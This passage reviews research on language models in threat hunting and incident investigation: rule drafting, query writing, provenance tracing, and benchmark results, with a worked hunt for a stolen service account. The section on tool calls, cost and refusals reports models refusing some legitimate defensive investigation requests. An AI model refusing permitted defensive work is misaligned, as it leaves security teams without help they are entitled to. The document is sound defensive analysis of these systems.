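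LLMCloudHunter drafts Sigma rules from reports on attacks in Amazon's cloud. It uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to extract details from each paragraph, then merges the draft rules, removes duplicates and adds the indicators. Schwartz and colleagues tested it on twelve reports. It extracted the attackers' API calls (requests to a cloud service, such as one to read a file) with 92% precision and 98% recall, where recall is the share of true items it found. For indicators, precision was 99% and recall was 98%. Across everything it extracted, including ATT&CK techniques and the details of each request, precision was lower, at 80%, as was recall, at 83%.

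Of the draft rules, 99.18% translated successfully into Splunk queries. The gap between that figure and the 80% shows that a successful translation proves little. None of these figures measures how many attacks the rules would catch in a company's logs. The researchers also wrote the reference answers and used the same reports for development and evaluation, so the system may do worse on new reports.

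One of its rules matches requests to read `terraform.tfstate`, a file that can contain passwords and details of a company's cloud systems, only if they come from one of four addresses that the report lists. An attacker who connects from any other address avoids the rule. Without the address condition, the rule would also match the company's own deployment software, which may read the file many times a day. Someone who knows the company's normal activity has to choose how broad the rule should be, because the report alone isn't enough to decide.

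AUTOSIGMA starts from existing rules to try to reduce drafting errors. It breaks an attack into single steps, retrieves similar rules from a public collection for each step, and has a model adapt them. A second model criticises the draft, and the two repeat this for up to five rounds. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues report that the system outperformed the alternatives they tested, but they also say the second model isn't meant to catch hallucinations. A detail that wasn't in the source report can therefore get past both models.

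In *Sigma-Hunter*, Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026) trained a small model on examples made from 3,635 existing detection rules. It scored 8.17 overall for rule quality, compared with 7.88 for the best general-purpose model and 4.61 for the same small model before this training. The trained model can run on a team's own hardware, which suits networks with no internet connection. Davaslioglu and Kompella also found that several general-purpose models produced correctly formatted rules with weak detection logic. A sensible check is therefore to run each draft rule against logs of a simulated attack and then against a few weeks of ordinary activity.

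### How models do at threat researchers' work

Chen and colleagues built the CyberThreat-Eval benchmark from the daily work of threat researchers at Microsoft. These researchers choose which published articles deserve attention, search for more material, and then write a report. This usually takes several hours per incident. Chen's team tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3-mini, and two models that Microsoft had trained further on security data. All four are well behind the leading models of 2026.

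In the first stage, the models rarely missed a relevant article but kept far too many irrelevant ones. Working from short descriptions, GPT-4o had a recall of 99% and a precision of 36%. These rates are consistent with 99 relevant articles in the set of 488, in which case GPT-4o kept 273 articles, 98 of them relevant, and a researcher would still have to read more than half of the set. With the full text, it kept all 99 relevant articles but 326 in total. The models also gave each article a priority from 1 to 5, which matched the experts' score only 55–60% of the time.

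The models saved more work in searching and explaining. From a single starting article, GPT-4o found an average of 3.5 pages with additional information about the incident. A model decided what counted as additional, and its instructions didn't include checking whether the new details were true. For explanations of how an incident happened, o3-mini scored above 4.4 out of 5 on all six criteria. Describing the attackers was harder, and GPT-4o averaged only 1.5 for accuracy. GPT-4o itself assigned these scores. Human experts had, however, checked a model judge on about 100 articles and, after two rounds of adjustment, agreed with it more than 95% of the time.

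The models were poor at technique mapping. GPT-4o's precision was 28% and its recall 23%, so most of its labels were wrong and it missed most of the techniques that experts had identified. o3-mini had higher precision, at 35%, but lower recall, at 18%. Further training on security data didn't help. Some of the errors may be defensible, because two experts can choose different techniques for the same sentence. Others are plain mistakes, such as pairing a correct technique number with the name of a different technique. A hunter who searches by technique would miss most of the relevant reports in a knowledge base labelled this way.

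Microsoft researchers use an agent that adds retrieval, expert feedback and checks against outside databases. With o3-mini, the agent raised the precision of technique mapping from 35% to 42%, while recall fell from 18% to 16%. Chen and colleagues write that the agent improved the precision of indicator extraction by 26 percentage points, but their detailed results show gains of only two to five points.

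Newer models may be better at extracting techniques. In tests by Meng and colleagues, GPT-5 had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.75, while GPT-4o's results at Microsoft work out at 0.25. However, Meng and colleagues built their tests partly by rewriting multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks as scenarios. Several specialised security models scored about 0.73 on the same task, so an easier test may explain much of the difference.

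### Failures that need no attacker

Meng and colleagues sorted the models' mistakes into three main kinds. For general-purpose models, contradictory sources led to failures in 36% of the test set, poor generalisation to new threats in 34%, and spurious correlations in 20%. A single case can involve more than one kind of mistake.

Sources can contradict each other when a vendor corrects an advisory but the old version stays online, or when two companies give the same malware different names, such as PlugX and Korplug. In one example, inconsistent reports led a model to attribute a single incident to two different groups. RAG doesn't resolve such conflicts by itself. An outdated advisory and its correction cover the same subject, so both may score highly in a similarity search, and the score doesn't show which is current.

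A model that generalises poorly falls back on familiar patterns. For example, one model predicted that attackers would use Cobalt Strike when they had already switched to newer malware called BumbleBee. Retrieval can help once someone has published a report on the change, but early in a campaign there may be no report to retrieve.

Spurious correlations often come from the way people write reports. When a security bulletin lists several vulnerabilities and fixes together, a model may connect a fix to the wrong vulnerability. Shared infrastructure causes similar confusion. One model attributed suspicious IcedID traffic to QakBot, a different malware family, because the indicators looked alike.

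The percentages are less certain than they look because the researchers used several of the tested models to classify the failures, and people reviewed less than 2% of the cases at that stage. The resulting distribution was close to one that human annotators produced, which is somewhat reassuring.

Meng and colleagues report that filtering the retrieved material and constraining the model's reasoning reduced failures. A SOC can do some of this with ordinary software, for example by marking advisories that a vendor has replaced and keeping a list of alternative malware names. When reliable sources still disagree, the tool can show the analyst both passages with their dates, because a single fluent answer would hide the disagreement. These measures help with honest errors. AUTOSIGMA's designers also assume that every report is authentic, but an attacker may be able to publish a false one.

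## How a language model carries out a threat hunt

A threat hunt checks an organisation's systems for attacker activity that threat intelligence has described elsewhere. *Leveraging LLMs for Non-Security Experts in Threat Hunting* (Konstantinou, Kasimatis and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle. Hunters form a hypothesis, choose the data and a method to test it, and use the result to start an incident response or to improve the organisation's logging and detection. A language model can help with a single step, such as writing a query, or work through the whole cycle as an agent.

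### Why the model has to query the logs

Suppose a hunter wants to check an account that produced 100,000 sign-in records in 30 days. A full record might take 200 tokens, so the records would total 20 million tokens, twenty times the capacity of a one-million-token context window. Software could feed them to the model in batches, but two sign-ins that look suspicious only together might end up in different batches.

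Cost is the other obstacle. *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models* (Muzammil, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-5 at $1.25 per million input tokens. At that price, one pass over the account's records costs $25, which a SOC could afford, but a pass over the ten billion events that a large deployment might collect in a day would cost $2.5 million.

A query lets the SIEM search all 100,000 records and return only three rows, which take up perhaps 100 tokens. But the model receives only what the query selects, so a mistake in the query can hide the intruder.

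### A worked hunt for a stolen service account

The company and numbers in this example are invented. A service account is one that a program, rather than a person, uses to sign in. This company's backup software uses an account called svc-backup to copy files from 400 machines every night. Accounts like this attract intruders because they often have wide access and passwords that rarely change.

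The agent starts from the hypothesis that someone has stolen the account's password and is using it from another machine. If so, the logs should show the account signing in from a machine other than the two backup servers. A vaguer hypothesis, such as "there is an intruder on the network", would give the agent nothing definite to search for.

Next, the agent looks up which tables the SIEM has and which fields they contain. It finds a table of sign-ins with the time, the account, and the source and target machines, and writes this query:

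```
LogonEvents
| where Timestamp > ago(30d)
| where AccountName == "svc-backup"
| where SourceHost !in ("backup01", "backup02")
| summarize signins = count() by SourceHost, TargetHost
```

The query returns nothing. That doesn't show the account is safe, so the agent runs a control query, which searches for something that should be there. It removes the line that excludes the backup servers and reruns the query. The backups ran every night, so there should be thousands of sign-ins, but the result is still empty.

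The agent then requests a few sample rows and finds that the table stores the account as "svc-backup@example.com". With the full name, the control query finds 100,000 sign-ins, and the original query returns three rows:

| Source | Target | Sign-ins |
|---|---|---|
| WS-117 | FS-02, a file server | 9 |
| WS-117 | DB-01, a database server | 4 |
| WS-117 | DC-01, a directory server | 1 |

If the corrected query had also returned nothing, the agent could have reported that all 100,000 recorded sign-ins came from the backup servers. That would have made the hypothesis less likely, but it wouldn't have ruled out a stolen password. The query would also return nothing if an intruder had worked from a backup server or signed in to a machine that doesn't send its logs to the SIEM.

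The agent now pivots, which means it takes a value from one result and searches for it elsewhere. The device register lists WS-117 as an accounts clerk's laptop. All 14 sign-ins took place between 22:41 and 23:26 on one Tuesday. The laptop's process log shows that at 22:33 an unfamiliar program read the part of memory where Windows keeps credentials. The svc-backup account opened 2,300 files on the file server that evening, but this is weak evidence because opening files is its normal job.

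Before reporting an intrusion, the agent should look for innocent explanations and work out what each one predicts:

| Innocent explanation | What the records should show | What they do show |
|---|---|---|
| The backup team moved a job to WS-117 | Sign-ins from it every night | Sign-ins on one evening |
| An administrator was repairing a backup | A failed job or a repair ticket | No failed jobs and no ticket |
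| Another machine was using the laptop's address | A lease to the other machine | A lease to WS-117 |

The missing ticket is weak evidence, since administrators sometimes forget to write one. The backup team could resolve the question with a short reply, so the agent should pass the question to a person.

A model given information about what is normal for an organisation can rule out more of these explanations by itself. ANCHOR, a system described in *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026), supplies this information and carries a record of the case from one period of logs to the next. On six public datasets, it recovered more indicators of compromise overall than earlier systems, and it kept this advantage when the systems used the same language model.

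Finally, the agent writes up the finding as probable theft of the account. It attaches the queries, the period they cover and the open questions, such as how the program got onto the laptop. It can also draft a detection rule that raises an alert when svc-backup signs in from a machine other than the two backup servers. Over the past 30 days, this rule would have matched only the 14 suspicious sign-ins. It will need an update when the company installs a third backup server.

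### Turning a question into a query

Early evidence on queries written by language models is discouraging. Konstantinou and colleagues tested whether people without security training could use such queries to find attackers who rely only on tools built into Windows, a technique known as "living off the land". It is hard to detect because administrators use the same tools every day.

The researchers carried out ten such techniques on test machines, including using a standard text-search program to find passwords in files. They ran control queries to check that the logs had recorded each action, and had to repeat the tests because some actions from the first round were missing. ChatGPT 3.5 and Gemini 1.0 then produced 180 queries for Microsoft Defender, Splunk and Elastic, another log-search product.

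Most of the queries failed, and none of those for Splunk found the activity. Queries usually failed because they searched the wrong table or index (a named store of logs). More detailed prompts didn't reliably help. When a prompt included an example of the command to look for, the models wrote queries that matched only that exact command, so an attacker could have avoided them by changing the command slightly.

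Both models are now very old, and unlike the agent in the worked hunt, neither could look up which tables existed. The study is therefore weak evidence of what a current agent can do. Its warning about empty results still applies, because a user without security training may well think an empty result means there was no attack.

Muzammil and colleagues measured how much it helps to give the model the schema, which lists the tables and their columns. They distinguished syntax errors, which break the grammar of the query language (for example, by leaving out a bracket), from schema errors, which refer to a column that the table doesn't have. Software embedded each of 230 test questions, retrieved the tables with the most similar descriptions, and added their columns and two example queries to the prompt.

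| Model and method | Valid syntax | Valid schema |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, question only | 97.0% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4o, with schema and examples | 96.1% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5, question only | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5, with schema and examples | 93.0% | 86.1% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, question only | 81.0% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, with schema and examples | 86.2% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek draft, corrected by Gemini 2.0 Flash with schema | 98.7% | 90.6% |

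GPT-4o could write grammatical KQL without the schema, but it needed the schema for the column names. The best results came from having a small model draft each query and a larger one correct it, which cost $0.21 for all 230 questions, compared with $3.00 for GPT-4o with the schema. The larger model also needed the schema. Without it, only 53.7% of the corrected queries had a valid schema, compared with 75.3% for the small model alone with its best prompt.

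When the researchers added stricter rules to the small model's prompt, including one to use only the listed columns, the model referred to undefined columns more often. A parser, a program that checks a query against the grammar and the schema, catches such errors more reliably than instructions do, and it catches them before the query runs. If a query names a column that doesn't exist, KQL also reports an error, which an agent can use to correct the query, whereas Splunk's search language usually returns no results and no error.

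A valid query can still answer the wrong question. In the study's opening example, an analyst asks which devices connected *to* an address in the past week. The accompanying query would run without an error, but it checks whether each device's latest successful connection came *from* that address, so it misses the connections the analyst asked about.

Muzammil's team also tested the two-model system against 83 queries that security practitioners had written for their own use. The system's queries had valid syntax in 96.4% of cases and a valid schema in 83.1%. But the values they filtered on, such as addresses, file hashes and dates, had an average overlap of only 0.10 with those in the practitioners' queries, where 1 would be a perfect match. Harmless additions also lower this score, so it somewhat exaggerates the problem, but a valid query with the wrong address is still useless. The researchers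 suggest retrieving values that occur in each column, which is how the agent in the worked hunt found the full account name.

### Constraining the query's syntax

Many organisations use SIEMs whose query languages are less common than KQL, so models have probably seen fewer examples of them in training. Saju and Azim (2026), in *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations*, tackle two of these, the languages of IBM QRadar and Google SecOps. Their method, called SQM (Syntax Query Metadata), adds three kinds of text to the prompt:

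1. lists of the keywords, functions and fields that the language allows, with the required order of clauses
2. extracts from the official documentation
3. working queries that analysts have used for similar purposes, which the software finds by comparing the analyst's request with a stored description of each query.

With this help, 88% of the queries ran without changes, while nearly all the queries from models without it needed editing. SQM also scored 0.384 on BLEU, compared with 0.149 for the best model on its own. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words a text shares with a reference, which makes it a weak test of a security query, because a query with one wrong digit in an address would score almost as well as the correct one.

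Saju and Azim describe the lists of allowed terms as hard constraints, but the software supplies them in the prompt, and a model can ignore text in its prompt. That may be one reason 12% of the queries still needed changes. An earlier system by Saju and colleagues, SynRAG, had already reached 85% without the stored descriptions.

SQM is the middle stage of a larger framework. In the first stage, three language models vote on which log entries are critical, and in the last, a model recommends how to close the incident. The vote missed 29% of the critical entries. In the set it was given, 40% of entries were critical, a far higher share than most SOCs see. SQM collects evidence only about flagged entries, so the framework investigates suspected attacks but doesn't hunt for those the vote missed.

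Saju and Azim report that the evidence from these queries raised the accuracy of the closing recommendation from 78.3% to 90.0%, but the lower figure is for GPT-4o-mini alone, and the higher one is for GPT-4o-mini combined with a second model, Gemma-3n. When each model used the evidence on its own, GPT-4o-mini stayed at 78.3%, while Gemma-3n rose from 73.2% to 84.8%. Saju and Azim also report that the average time per ticket fell from about four hours to ten minutes, but they don't describe a controlled comparison.

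### Labelling scripts

Some hunts turn up material that a person has to read, such as scripts in PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows. Splunk's *Defending at Machine-Speed* reports a test in which three small open models, Llama3-8B, Gemma 1.1-7B and Mistral 0.3-7B, labelled 2,000 PowerShell scripts, half of them malicious. All three models are well behind current ones. For each script, they received the script itself and a one-line instruction to answer "malicious" or "benign".

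The models caught 99.5–100% of the malicious scripts (recall), and 70–80% of the scripts they flagged were malicious (precision). The test used equal numbers of malicious and harmless scripts, so even the best model wrongly flagged about 250 of the 1,000 harmless ones. Splunk, which sells the software used in the test, describes the false positives as few. The recall and precision figures leave out the 2.4–5.7% of scripts for which a model gave no usable answer.

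Malicious scripts are probably much rarer in a real hunt, so precision would fall, as it does for alerts. If ten of 1,000 scripts were malicious, a model with the same error rates would flag about 260 scripts, and fewer than 4% of those would be malicious.

Splunk estimates that an analyst who spends five minutes on each of 1,000 scripts needs 83 hours, while a model that takes two seconds each needs 33 minutes. It describes the model as 250 times faster, but these figures make it 150 times faster. An analyst would still have to read the roughly 260 scripts the model flags, which takes nearly 22 hours. The team would therefore save about three-quarters of the time if nobody checks the scripts the model labels benign.

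A script's text may not be enough to judge whether it is malicious. A script that copies every user's mailbox could belong to a thief or to an administrator moving the company to a new mail system. The models in this test had no information about who ran the script or what happened next.

In Splunk's proposed workflow, an ordinary query first scores scripts for suspicious features, such as encoded commands, and the model labels only those with high scores. Sahay, Eapen and colleagues (2026) use a similar arrangement for network traffic in *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting*. Smaller machine-learning models rank the traffic, ChatGPT analyses only the high-priority part, and Splunk queries then check the results. Filtering first keeps costs down, but a filter may discard an attack before it reaches the language model.

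### Following causes through a provenance graph

In the worked hunt, the agent had to figure out that the program on the laptop and the later sign-ins were linked. A provenance graph stores many such links in advance. Its nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections. Each edge records an event (*u*, *v*, *r*, *t*), which means that *u* did *r* to *v* at time *t*. For example, a mail program might write a file at 22:20, and a new process might start from that file at 22:25. Someone who suspects the process can follow the edges back to the email.

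Tracing an event back to its origin is difficult because ordinary programs touch many files. If each item has ten possible causes, going back four steps leads to 10,000 paths. In *SherAgent*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) keep this manageable by filtering the results of each query. Their system fetches the possible causes of an event, a language model discards the unlikely ones, and the search continues from the rest. They developed it with the SOC of a large internet company and report that an investigation costs less than $0.10 and takes under four minutes. However, if the model wrongly discards the real cause, the system may be unable to trace the event any further back.

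Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *LLM-driven Provenance Forensics for Threat Investigation and Detection*, start from threat reports instead. Their system, ProvSEEK, works roughly as follows:

1. It retrieves passages from threat reports and extracts the files, processes and addresses that the attackers used.
2. It plans a series of limited database queries. For a file, it searches for both the full path and the name alone, in case the attacker moved it.
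3. It merges repeated events into a single record with a count, which keeps the results short.
4. If the evidence has gaps, it plans further queries, such as a search for network connections made by a process it has just found. A fixed limit on the number of steps prevents an endless search.
5. It checks that every item in its account of the attack matches a row in the database, and then writes a summary.

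The check in step 5 guards against a serious weakness of language models, their tendency to invent evidence. *HunterAgent* (2026) points out that a single invented link can spoil an entire investigation report, and its system also uses ordinary software with fixed rules to decide which links to accept. Such a check can catch an invented file, but not a misunderstanding of a real one. For example, the 2,300 files that svc-backup opened would pass the check whether an intruder or the backup software had opened them.

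Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu tested ProvSEEK on six sets of logs from exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which one team attacked computers and another defended them. ProvSEEK's precision ranged from 65% to 90% and its recall from 77% to 92%. A simpler agent without the planning and follow-up tools had 50% to 59% precision and 51% to 60% recall. ORTHRUS, a detector without a language model, found at most 41% of the attack traces, but it was more precise than ProvSEEK on two of the six sets.

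The comparison may favour ProvSEEK. The researchers used DARPA's reports on these exercises to test how well the system extracts intelligence. If the same reports were available in the detection test, ProvSEEK had descriptions of the attacks it was looking for, while ORTHRUS had to detect unusual behaviour without them. A hunter with a good report about the right attacker would have a similar advantage, but the results would then be weak evidence of how well ProvSEEK detects attacks that nobody has described. The paper is also unfinished in places, with a placeholder where one result should be.

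With the automatic version of GPT-5, ProvSEEK used 20,000 to 29,000 tokens per investigation query, about a thousandth of the 20 million needed to read the records in the earlier example. Each query took 14 to 17 minutes on average, which is acceptable for an overnight hunt but slow for an analyst waiting to ask the next question.

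## How well models find and investigate intrusions in tests

The best published scores for finding and investigating intrusions range from under 4% to over 90%. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly flagged an average of 3.8% of malicious events. In *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), a later version, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 93.9% of the points in an investigation exercise. The newer model is probably better, but the tests also differ in how much information the model starts with, whether it could have learned the answers in training, and what counts as correct.

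### Hunting without a starting point

Chona and colleagues built their test from recordings of 106 real attack procedures in a public collection. Their software combines the recordings into longer campaigns, shifts the times and disguises the names of users and machines, which makes it harder for a model to recognise a recording from its training data. The agent receives a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, without being told which computer, account or day to look at. It searches the records with SQL, the standard language for database queries, and has to submit the exact timestamp of each malicious event.

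Researchers tested five models on 26 attack campaigns, and no run found every malicious event. To pass, a model needed at least 50% recall on every ATT&CK tactic, which the researchers consider the minimum for an agent that works unsupervised. Opus 4.6 reached 50% on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models didn't reach it on any.

An agent can find only 3.8% of all malicious events but at least half of those in each of five tactics if the events are spread unevenly. A password-guessing attack may produce hundreds of nearly identical records, while installing a backdoor may leave only a few. Suppose a campaign has 1,000 malicious events, with ten in each of five tactics and 950 across the other eight tactics. An agent that flags six events in each of the five small tactics and eight of the other 950 has 60% recall on five tactics but finds only 38 events overall, or 3.8%. Recall on tactics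 may also have been measured in larger units than single events, which would produce the same kind of gap.

The gap was just as wide in an edition with 11 models, published later in April 2026. Opus 4.6 again did best. It found an average of 46% of the attack evidence per tactic (Williams, 2026, *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail*) but only 4.49% of the individual events (Black Hat MEA, *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*). The score therefore differs about tenfold depending on the unit. The figure per tactic is probably the better guide to whether a hunter would notice an intrusion, because one confirmed event is enough to start an incident response. The figure per event matters more when the team later works out which machines and accounts the intruder used. Both figures measure recall, so they don't account for harmless events the agent flagged.

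Chona and colleagues used Sigma rules to decide which events in their test were malicious, so a SIEM running the same rules should match most of those events at very little cost. The results suggest that an agent searching from scratch is a poor substitute for good detection rules. They are weaker evidence about how well agents find attacks that no rule matches, which are the main reason to hunt.

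In the 11-model edition, each agent could run 50 queries. Some stopped early, although an agent has no way to know how many malicious events remain. The better results were also expensive. Opus 4.6 cost $17.98 per run, roughly 95 times as much as Google's Gemini 3 Flash at $0.19, and found about three times as many events. Gemini found 1.44% of them. MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* reports that Opus 4.7 was also tested, so the newer version didn't beat the older one.

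Kumar is the founder and chief executive of Simbian, which sells AI agents for SOC work and threat hunting. He argues that a model needs a "harness", meaning software that supplies context and directs the investigation. Low scores for models without a harness help sell his company's product. Kumar also told Williams that Simbian had reached 95% accuracy in customers' networks, but the article doesn't explain how the company measured this. As the example with 10,000 alerts showed, high accuracy can mean little when attacks are rare.

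### Questions about a known intrusion

Kassianik and colleagues used version 1 of Boss of the SOC (BOTS), an investigation competition whose data Splunk released publicly in 2017. Players search the logs of a fictional company, Wayne Enterprises, after an attack on its website and an infection with ransomware, malware that locks files and demands payment. The 31 scored questions are worth 10,300 points. Players who answer incorrectly receive a hint, which reduces the points for a later correct answer.

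The agents could search the logs in Splunk, run code and make a few lookups on outside services. The researchers filtered web searches to exclude published solutions. For 23 of the questions, the prompt included answers to earlier questions that the new question depended on.

This is much easier than an open hunt, because the agent is told that an attack took place and asked for particular facts about it. In the earlier hunt for the stolen service account, this would be like telling the agent that someone had misused svc-backup and asking which laptop they had used. The agent would still need a correct query, but it wouldn't have to find the suspicious account or decide when to stop.

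BOTS is also old and public, and its solutions have been published. A model may therefore have learned some of the answers in training, a problem called contamination. Kassianik and colleagues checked for this by giving models the questions without logs or tools, once with the answers to earlier questions in the prompt and once with the question alone.

| Model | Question only | No logs, earlier answers given | Logs and tools |
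|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |

Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% with the logs, but it earned half the points without them. Its high score is therefore weak evidence that it can find the answers by investigating. Fable 5, also from Anthropic, scored slightly lower with the logs but only 14.6% without them, so its result is better evidence of skill at searching logs.

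The middle column is arguably the fairer comparison, because the full runs also included earlier answers for most questions. Compared with that column, access to the logs and tools added 19 points to Opus 4.8's score and 68.5 to Fable 5's. The earlier answers helped some models far more than others. They raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score without logs by almost 27 points, perhaps because the details helped it recall a solution it partly remembered, or because they made the next answer easier to guess.

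These differences don't measure investigative skill directly. Opus 4.8 might have found many of the remembered answers in the logs anyway, in which case subtracting 50.0 from 93.9 understates its ability. But it might also have used partial memories to decide where to search for the rest, in which case the subtraction overstates its ability. A low score without logs also doesn't prove that a model never saw the solutions, because the model may fail to recall an answer but recognise it in the search results, or it may be less inclined to guess.

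Kassianik and colleagues call the models' ability to answer without logs consistent with contamination, but they don't claim to know the cause. Some points may have come from clues in the questions or from general knowledge about the ransomware. They ran each control only once, while the full scores average three runs. Tests on private or very recent incidents would avoid much of the contamination problem. Testers could also change the names, addresses and other details, as Chona and colleagues did in part, so that a memorised answer becomes wrong.

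### Tool calls, cost and refusals

More searching didn't generally bring higher scores on BOTS. Over the full run, Opus 4.8 made 603 tool calls and Fable 5 made 309. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheaper model from a Chinese company, made 4,450 and earned 73.0% of the points. When the researchers doubled its spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 per attempt, it made 4,938 calls and earned 73.9%, a difference well within the margin of error.

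Opus 4.8 also cost the least for its score, at $2.98 per 1,000 points, compared with $6.76 for GPT-5.5. A low price per token can therefore be a poor guide to the cost of an investigation. These costs cover the model and paid lookups, but not the Splunk system or the time an analyst spends checking the answer. Each lookup of a domain's past ownership records cost $1.29, so an agent that buys records it doesn't need can quickly add to the bill.

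Kassianik and colleagues attribute the best results to disciplined use of tools. They say extra spending on BOTS often pays for more searches after the agent has missed the important field. Memorization may be part of the explanation, since a model that has memorized an answer needs few searches to confirm it. But Fable 5 made the fewest calls and had little success without the logs, so memorization is unlikely to explain everything.

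The researchers ran many of the same models on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges, and compared each run with what it would have achieved under a limit of $0.80 per attempt. Spending beyond that limit raised an earlier Opus 4.8 run from 55.6% to 74.4% on Cybench, but only from 91.3% to 93.9% on BOTS. A model at 91.3% has little room to improve, so this is weaker evidence of a difference between attack and defence than it seems. GPT-5.5, which had more room, gained 6.9 points on BOTS and 2.6 on Cybench.

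Refusals are another practical problem. AI companies train models and add filters to block help with hacking, but an investigator's request can look like an attacker's. For example, both may ask what a malicious script does. On BOTS, the researchers recorded a refusal in 5 of Fable 5's 93 attempts, 2 of Opus 4.8's and none of the GPT models'. On the hacking challenges, Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. The safeguards therefore blocked some defensive work, but far more offensive work. The counts are approximate because software identified refusals partly by looking for typical phrases.

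OpenAI offers a verification process that can change how its models respond to security requests. After the researchers' account passed the first tier, Sol's score on the hacking challenges rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. Its BOTS score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%, and the other two GPT-5.6 models also lost more than 12 points on BOTS. The researchers don't attribute the changes to verification alone, because the runs took place on different dates and OpenAI may have changed its systems. Shifts this large make the ranking of the top five models on BOTS very uncertain. A SOC that depends on an outside model should probably rerun its own tests regularly, even if the model's name stays the same.

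### Following the evidence from an alert

Investigating an alert is a more common job than an open hunt or answering a set of questions about a known attack, and it falls between the two. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2026) simulated eight multi-stage attacks on a fictional company in Microsoft's cloud. The agent can query 57 tables of logs, one of which has 139 columns.

The questions come from a graph that links each alert to the accounts, machines and addresses listed in it, so an investigator can move between two alerts that involve the same laptop, for example. For each question, software chooses a starting alert and a second alert. The agent receives details from the first and has to find something connected to the second. The shortest path between them serves as a sample solution, but the agent can also reach the answer another way.

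A correct answer earns a reward of 1. A wrong answer can earn partial credit if it contains intermediate results from the model solution. The last result before the answer is worth 0.4, the one before that 0.4² = 0.16, and so on. Suppose the path runs from a phishing email to an account, then to a laptop and finally to the attacker's address. An agent that names only the laptop earns 0.4, and one that names both the account and the laptop earns 0.56.

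Microsoft, which employs nine of the twelve researchers, promotes this step-by-step scoring as more informative than a pass or fail. The scoring shows how far an agent got, but it makes the average harder to interpret. For example, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average reward of 0.606, which it could have reached by answering half the questions correctly and averaging 0.21 on the rest. Its results ranged from 0.49 for a long intrusion by human operators to 0.83 for a takeover of business email accounts.

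ExCyTIn-Bench gives useful evidence about progress between generations of models, because all of them answered the same questions:

| Model | Average reward |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.293 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.338 |
| o3 | 0.456 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.582 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.606 |

The best models of late 2025 scored roughly twice as high as GPT-4o, from 2024. But all the questions come from alerts that existing detection tools had raised, so the improvement is in investigating detected attacks and may not carry over to hunting for attacks that raised no alert.

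*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) also starts each investigation with an alert but leaves the scope open. A typical alert names one employee who received a suspicious email, and the agent has to find out what happened, which indicators belong to the attack and how much harm it did. The researchers, who work at Legion Security, generate the logs of a simulated company and insert one of 74 attack scenarios. They choose new victims and attacker addresses for each run so that a model can't answer from memory.

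Their software also creates harmless activity that resembles an attack, including late-night sessions, bulk file operations and logins by travelling employees. Like the 03:12 login, these events look suspicious until the investigator knows more about the person involved. The smaller of the two companies has more than 300 employees and about 600,000 events.

The researchers built five agents around GPT-5.5. One could alternate freely between reasoning and searching, another had a critic that reviewed its first report, and a third divided the work among specialists. Depending on the design, the agents' reports included 82–88% of the attack's indicators. Of the indicators they reported, 61–72% were correct, and the rest belonged to harmless activity.

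Precision varied widely between models. In a smaller set of runs, Claude Opus 4.7 found 82% of the indicators with 56% precision when it searched freely. With the work divided among specialists, it found 99%, but precision fell to 40%. Collecting more evidence evidently didn't help it decide which evidence belonged to the attack.

The GPT-5.5 agents also came across 89–97% of the attack's events while searching. This isn't directly comparable to the 3.8% in Chona and colleagues' test, because the two tests count events differently. Amouyal and colleagues count an event if it appears in the agent's search results, even if the agent never identifies it as malicious. Chona and colleagues count it only if the agent submits its exact timestamp. The tests differ in other ways too, as the LEGION agents started from an alert and used a newer model.

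Tripling the amount of misleading harmless activity in LEGION had almost no effect on the agents' performance. They had more trouble with attacks that didn't include an obviously malicious act. In one scenario, an attacker diverted invoice payments through ordinary-looking emails sent over several weeks, and the agents reached only 38–75% of the expected conclusions. They also struggled with a case in which an employee downloaded large numbers of files before resigning. The employee had permission to open the files, so the evidence was the unusual volume and timing of the downloads.

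### How much help the agent receives

Researchers disagree about whether agents do better with a fixed procedure or with freedom to investigate. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) favour more structure in *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting*. Their benchmark, CyberTeam, covers 30 tasks in four stages: identifying the attacker, analysing the attacker's behaviour, setting priorities and choosing a response. They order the tasks so that each receives the results it depends on, and provide nine standard operations, such as extracting names or retrieving documents, specifying which suit each task.

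To identify the group behind an attack, for example, the model extracts the names in a report, retrieves related documents, and then matches the results to a known group. Meng and colleagues found that following set steps like these worked better than open-ended methods, in which the model plans its own reasoning. Most of CyberTeam's material comes from vulnerability databases and threat reports, so the result is only weak evidence of how well models search millions of raw log records.

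Amouyal and colleagues found the opposite when they compared their agents with expert-written playbooks. The playbooks ran a fixed series of searches for each of four alert types, and a model wrote a report from the results. The agents did significantly better at finding evidence and at balancing precision with recall.

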